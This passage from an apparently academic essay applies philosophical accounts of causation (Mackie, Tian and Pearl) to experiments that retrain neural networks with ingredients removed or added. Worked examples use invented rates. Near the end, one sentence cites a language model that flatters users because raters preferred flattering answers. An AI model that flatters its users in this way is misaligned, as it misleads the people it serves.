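The grid-cell experiments fit this pattern. In Sorscher and colleagues' networks, hexagonal maps required both a centre-surround target and a ban on negative activity. But Schaeffer and colleagues later produced grid cells without any place-cell targets. A centre-surround target is therefore a necessary part of one sufficient set of conditions, but other sufficient sets don't include it.

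Mackie points out that people can know that A is such a part without being able to list everything in X or Y. This helps with retraining, because nobody can list every detail of a recipe that matters. Some causes belong to every sufficient set. The yellow fever virus is one, since nobody gets the disease without it, although immune people can be exposed to it and stay healthy. An experiment with one recipe cannot show that a cause is necessary in this stronger sense, because that is a claim about all recipes.

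When results are clear-cut, they support these conclusions:

| Result | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the ingredient eliminates the property | Networks need the ingredient, given the rest of this recipe | That the ingredient is enough alone, or that other recipes need it |
| The property survives the removal | Networks can acquire the property without the ingredient | That the ingredient did nothing in the original network |
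| Adding the ingredient produces the property | The ingredient is enough, given the rest of this recipe | That other networks acquired the property in the same way |
| Adding the ingredient changes nothing | The ingredient is not enough in this recipe | That it is irrelevant, since it may need a partner |

### Causes with backups and causes with partners

In another of Mackie's examples, lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp throws a burning cigarette into the straw. Either alone would have burned the barn down, and people hesitate to call either one the cause. In a third, Smith and Jones commit a crime for a gang that would otherwise have sent someone else. They clearly caused the crime, even though it would have happened without them.

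Training text can also contain redundant causes. In the "a beautiful five days" study, for example, removing related constructions had much less effect when direct examples remained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how geneticists deal with this problem. If a second gene takes over whenever the first one fails, disabling the first changes nothing, so geneticists disable the second gene and then vary the first.

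Researchers can do the same by training networks with all four combinations of two ingredients. The shares of networks with the property might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Ingredients in the recipe | If A and B are redundant | If A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Only B | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If the ingredients are redundant, removing either one from the full recipe has no effect, but adding either one to the bare recipe raises the rate by 0.8. If both are required, removing either one lowers the rate by 0.8, but adding one alone has no effect. Researchers who only remove ingredients will therefore miss redundant causes, and those who only add them will miss causes that work only together, such as Chan and colleagues' bursty data and rare characters.

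Researchers also can't always assign each ingredient a fixed share of an effect. When A and B need each other, removing either one reduces the effect by 0.8. These losses add up to 1.6, but removing both reduces the effect by only 0.8. In the redundant case, the separate losses add up to zero.

Even comparing all four combinations of A and B cannot show whether B is active in every ordinary run or takes over only when A is missing, because the rates are the same in both cases. To find out, researchers have to examine ordinary runs as they develop, for instance by checking whether the structure that B produces is present at any checkpoint.

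### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Most results are less clear-cut. In the invented experiment, 90% of networks had the property under the original recipe and 30% had it without the ingredient. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities for such cases. Applied to training runs, they are:

- The probability of necessity: among runs that had the ingredient and acquired the property, the share that would have lacked the property without the ingredient.
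- The probability of sufficiency: among runs that had neither, the share that would have acquired the property if they had been given the ingredient.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency: among all runs, the share that would have the property with the ingredient and lack it without.

The calculation assumes that the recipe was assigned to runs without regard to how they would turn out. Tian and Pearl call this exogeneity, and it holds if researchers choose the seeds in advance. Each seed then belongs to one of four groups. Let d be the share of seeds that give the property only with the ingredient. The two rates determine the rest:

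- property either way: 0.9 − d
- property neither way: 0.7 − d
- property only without the ingredient: d − 0.6

No share can be negative, so d must lie between 0.6 and 0.7.

A further assumption, monotonicity, narrows this to one value. Here it means that removing the ingredient never creates the property in a run that would otherwise lack it. The last group is then empty, and d is 0.6:

| Probability | Formula | With monotonicity | Without it |
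|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | d ÷ 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Sufficiency | d ÷ 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.86 to 1 |
| Necessity and sufficiency | d | 0.60 | 0.60 to 0.70 |

If monotonicity holds, two-thirds of the networks that had the property under the original recipe would have lacked it without the ingredient. Of the networks that lacked the property under the altered recipe, 86% would have had it with the ingredient. In 60% of all runs, the network would have the property with the ingredient and lack it without.

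Without monotonicity, the ingredient may prevent the property in up to 10% of runs. For the overall rates to stay the same, it must then produce the property in more of the other runs, so all three probabilities can only rise.

The invented experiment's other pair of rates is 0.6 with the ingredient and 0 without it. These rates give a probability of necessity of 1 but a probability of sufficiency of only 0.6, because 40% of runs with the ingredient still don't produce the property. This calculation doesn't require assuming monotonicity, because no network trained without the ingredient has the property.

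Monotonicity is doubtful for neural networks. Jordan's runs diverged after a tiny change to one starting weight, so changing the recipe could easily turn some failed runs into successes by chance. At the extreme, a seed's results under the two recipes would be independent. The share of runs that depend on the ingredient would then be 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, which gives 0.70 for necessity and 0.90 for sufficiency.

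Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, reach the same three values in a different way, by studying processes that stay random even when every cause is fixed. If there are also no hidden causes, the probability of necessity is the share of runs without the ingredient that lack the property, and the probability of sufficiency is the share of runs with the ingredient that have the property. If hidden causes are possible and nothing more is known about them, Tian and Pearl's ranges still apply.

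Researchers can train the same seed under both recipes and count the four groups directly, whereas doctors can't observe how the same patient would fare both with and without a drug. Suppose that 13 of 20 seeds give the property only with the ingredient, 5 give it either way, 1 gives it only without the ingredient and 1 never gives it. The property still appears in 18 runs with the ingredient and 6 without it. The estimates are now 13 ÷ 18 = 0.72 for necessity, 13 ÷ 14 = 0.93 for sufficiency and 13 ÷ 20 = 0.65 for both, and they don't require assuming monotonicity.

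As with any paired runs, this works only if the seed fixes the same random choices under both recipes. Counting the groups also cannot separate the ingredient's effects from the effects of rounding differences.

All these figures are calculated as if the rates were exactly 0.9 and 0.3, but each rate is an estimate from 20 runs. If the true rates were 0.8 and 0.45, the probability of necessity could be as low as 0.44.

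### When nothing seems to change

A property that appears in a few altered runs may still depend heavily on the ingredient those runs lack. Suppose three out of three altered runs have the property. The true rate could still be as low as 37%, since that rate would produce three out of three about 5% of the time. If the rate in unaltered runs is 90%, the experiment has not ruled out a fall of more than 50 percentage points. If 20 out of 20 altered runs had the property, a true rate below 86% would be unlikely.

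If a measurement is too crude, it can miss a real difference between training runs, however many runs are compared. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) report that the Pythia team had predicted a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training, but the team's first experiments suggested that order made no difference. Later studies with better methods, including Lesci and colleagues' work on memorisation, supported the original prediction.

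A convincing null result should come with evidence that the experiment could have detected an effect. One way to show this is to make a change with a known effect and confirm that the same number of runs and the same measurement reveal it. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this by testing their method for finding interactions on benchmarks that were likely to affect each other. Even then, a null result is evidence only against effects at least as large as those the experiment could detect.

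### Compared with what?

Someone who asks why a man has skin cancer may want to know why he developed it now and not earlier. Exposure to radiation could explain that. But it cannot explain why he developed cancer when other exposed men did not. Mackie calls the range of cases being compared the causal field. Anything that all the cases share is part of the field and cannot explain a difference within it.

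The face inversion effect in a face-recognition network has three correct explanations, depending on which network it is compared with. The effect differs from that of an untrained network because the face-recognition network has been trained, and from that of an object-recognition network with matched exposure because it learned to tell faces apart. It differs from that of a network trained to recognise inverted faces because the face-recognition network was trained on upright ones.

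Researchers can delete a sentence from a corpus, but they cannot train a network without an objective, so they have to replace the original objective with another. The effect they measure may depend on which replacement they choose. Data can raise the same problem. Whether Engels and Nanda's example conversations made a difference to the unwanted traits depends on whether the alternative is no answer or a different teacher's answer.

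The effect of a change can also depend on the rest of the recipe. Interventionist definitions include the background circumstances, much as König and colleagues include the original recipe in theirs. If researchers pool several model families, an average effect of zero could come from a change that helps in half the families and harms in the other half. The change would then make a difference in every family despite having no average effect.

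### A recipe and one particular network

Averages over seeds support a general claim such as "this recipe tends to produce face-selective units", but they do not establish why one particular network has them. The same distinction separates "smoking causes cancer", which is about a type of event, from "Jones's smoking caused his cancer", which is about one case.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show how much an average leaves out. If f is the result of a run and f̂ is a prediction based only on the recipe without its seed, the average squared error is

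E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

A better prediction can remove the first term. The second comes from the random choices in training, so no prediction based on the data can reduce it. If 30% of runs have a property, the best prediction for each run is 0.3, and the second term is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Ilyas and Engstrom therefore fix the starting weights and data order and ask how this particular model would have turned out with slightly different data. Their method traces how counting each example slightly more or less would affect every later training step. They tested it on an image classifier by removing random sets of 1% of the training examples. Its predicted errors had a correlation of 0.96 with the errors of models actually retrained without those examples, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods.

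This is good evidence that questions about one network can have definite answers. However, the method requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not. Removing 1% of the examples is also a much smaller change than replacing the objective.

It is less clear whether a run with another seed trains the same network. On one view, it trains a different one, because it starts and ends with different weights. The new network would then be more like a sibling of the original than the same individual in other circumstances. On this view, we can learn what would have happened to the original network only by rerunning training with the original seed.

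The other view is that the seed is an incidental detail of the network's history. Mackie notes that when people say a house caught fire because of some feature, they imply that it would have been the same house without that feature. If the developer had typed a different seed, they would have released a model under the same name, for the same purpose, and most users would never have known. If researchers want to explain that product's behaviour, they can reasonably count networks trained with other seeds as versions of it.

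Whether to average over seeds depends on what needs explaining. Biderman and colleagues point out that averaging treats the details of each run as noise. That is right for a regularity such as the face inversion effect, but for a failed run such as PolyPythias' seed 3, it would discard what needs explaining. Biderman and colleagues add that papers on tracing behaviour to data often confuse explaining a regularity with explaining a single run.

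Even with the same seed, a large change early in training can produce a very different network, so the two networks may share little beyond their starting weights and data order. If training is repeatable, each network with the property would either have kept it or lost it if trained without the ingredient. A probability of necessity of 0.67 means that 67% of those networks would have lost the property, not that each one was two-thirds dependent on the ingredient.

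Averages can also hide changes that matter for individual networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, recommend predicting the whole distribution of results across runs, because some training examples change it drastically without necessarily moving the average. For example, if every network scored 50 before a change, and half scored 0 and half scored 100 after it, the average effect would be zero even though every network's score had changed.

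### Whether "it was trained that way" is an explanation

In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson distinguishes two ways to explain a phenomenon. An etiological explanation describes what led to it, such as explaining thirst by dehydration. A constitutive explanation describes the parts that produce it and how they work together, such as explaining a nerve impulse by the opening and closing of channels in the cell membrane. Retraining mainly provides etiological explanations, while switching off parts of a trained network contributes to constitutive ones.

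For interventionists, the first kind can be a full explanation. They hold that explaining something means showing what it depends on, and so answering questions about how it would have been if things had been different. Researchers can answer such questions directly with a set of retraining experiments. Biderman and colleagues also argue that asking why a model developed a behaviour is more scientific than asking only why it gave a particular answer, since the result can apply to every model the same process produces.

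In one example, a network's history changed how researchers understood its parts. Units that respond to only one kind of thing once seemed a promising way to explain how networks work. Researchers then found that such units can harm performance, and a later study explained this by showing that they were left over from early training. A researcher who looked only at the finished network could have mistaken these units for an important part of how it works.

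One objection to this kind of explanation is that "it was trained that way" may identify where a property came from without explaining how it arose. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes causal-mechanistic explanation as a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. A retraining contrast leaves a very large gap, because it connects one part of the training setup to the finished network and skips all the updates between them. Kanwisher and colleagues' "why of the why" is a question about this gap.

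Researchers can also control something without being able to explain it. Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, discuss an experiment in which researchers used an artificial network to design pictures that drove cells in a monkey's visual cortex beyond their usual maximum. Grujičić and Illari count this as progress in prediction and control, but not yet as an explanation of how the brain recognises objects, because researchers still could not say which parts carry out which operations. Someone who can reliably remove a property by deleting a dataset may likewise be unable to explain that property. Biderman and colleagues accept a version of this point, since a developer could find a working recipe by trying enough settings, without knowing why it works.

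But an explanation also has to pick out what matters, so detail alone is not enough. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single enormous formula, which would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular situation. A record of every weight update would have the same problem.

Retraining is especially good for explaining why many different networks share a property. Thompson describes minimal-model explanations, which account for a shared pattern by finding which differences between systems are irrelevant to it. If a property survives changes of seed, architecture and optimizer but disappears when the task changes, researchers learn that they can ignore the first three when explaining it. They may not need to know the exact mechanism in each network, which could differ between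 networks.

Saying that a model "was trained that way" therefore explains its behavior only if the claim is specific enough. Nearly every language model learned from human text, so that fact cannot explain why one flatters its users and another does not. An explanation, although an incomplete one, would be that the model flatters users because raters preferred flattering answers, and that models trained without those ratings do not.

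Knowing the mechanism makes such an explanation more useful, because it helps predict the results of untried changes. If attention sinks exist because some heads need somewhere to put unwanted attention, then a gate that cannot close should leave them mostly intact, which is what Qiu and colleagues found. Knowing only that one type of gate removes sinks would not have led to that prediction. Knowing the mechanism can also reveal whether a backup mechanism was active and whether a change worked for the intended reason.

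*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that work on the insides of networks has mostly described the mechanisms they have learned, and less often how and why those mechanisms form. Gibson and colleagues' experiments are an exception. Any retraining experiment changes the training, but theirs also tested a specific account of how training produces the result, by slowing only the part of the network that becomes an induction head.
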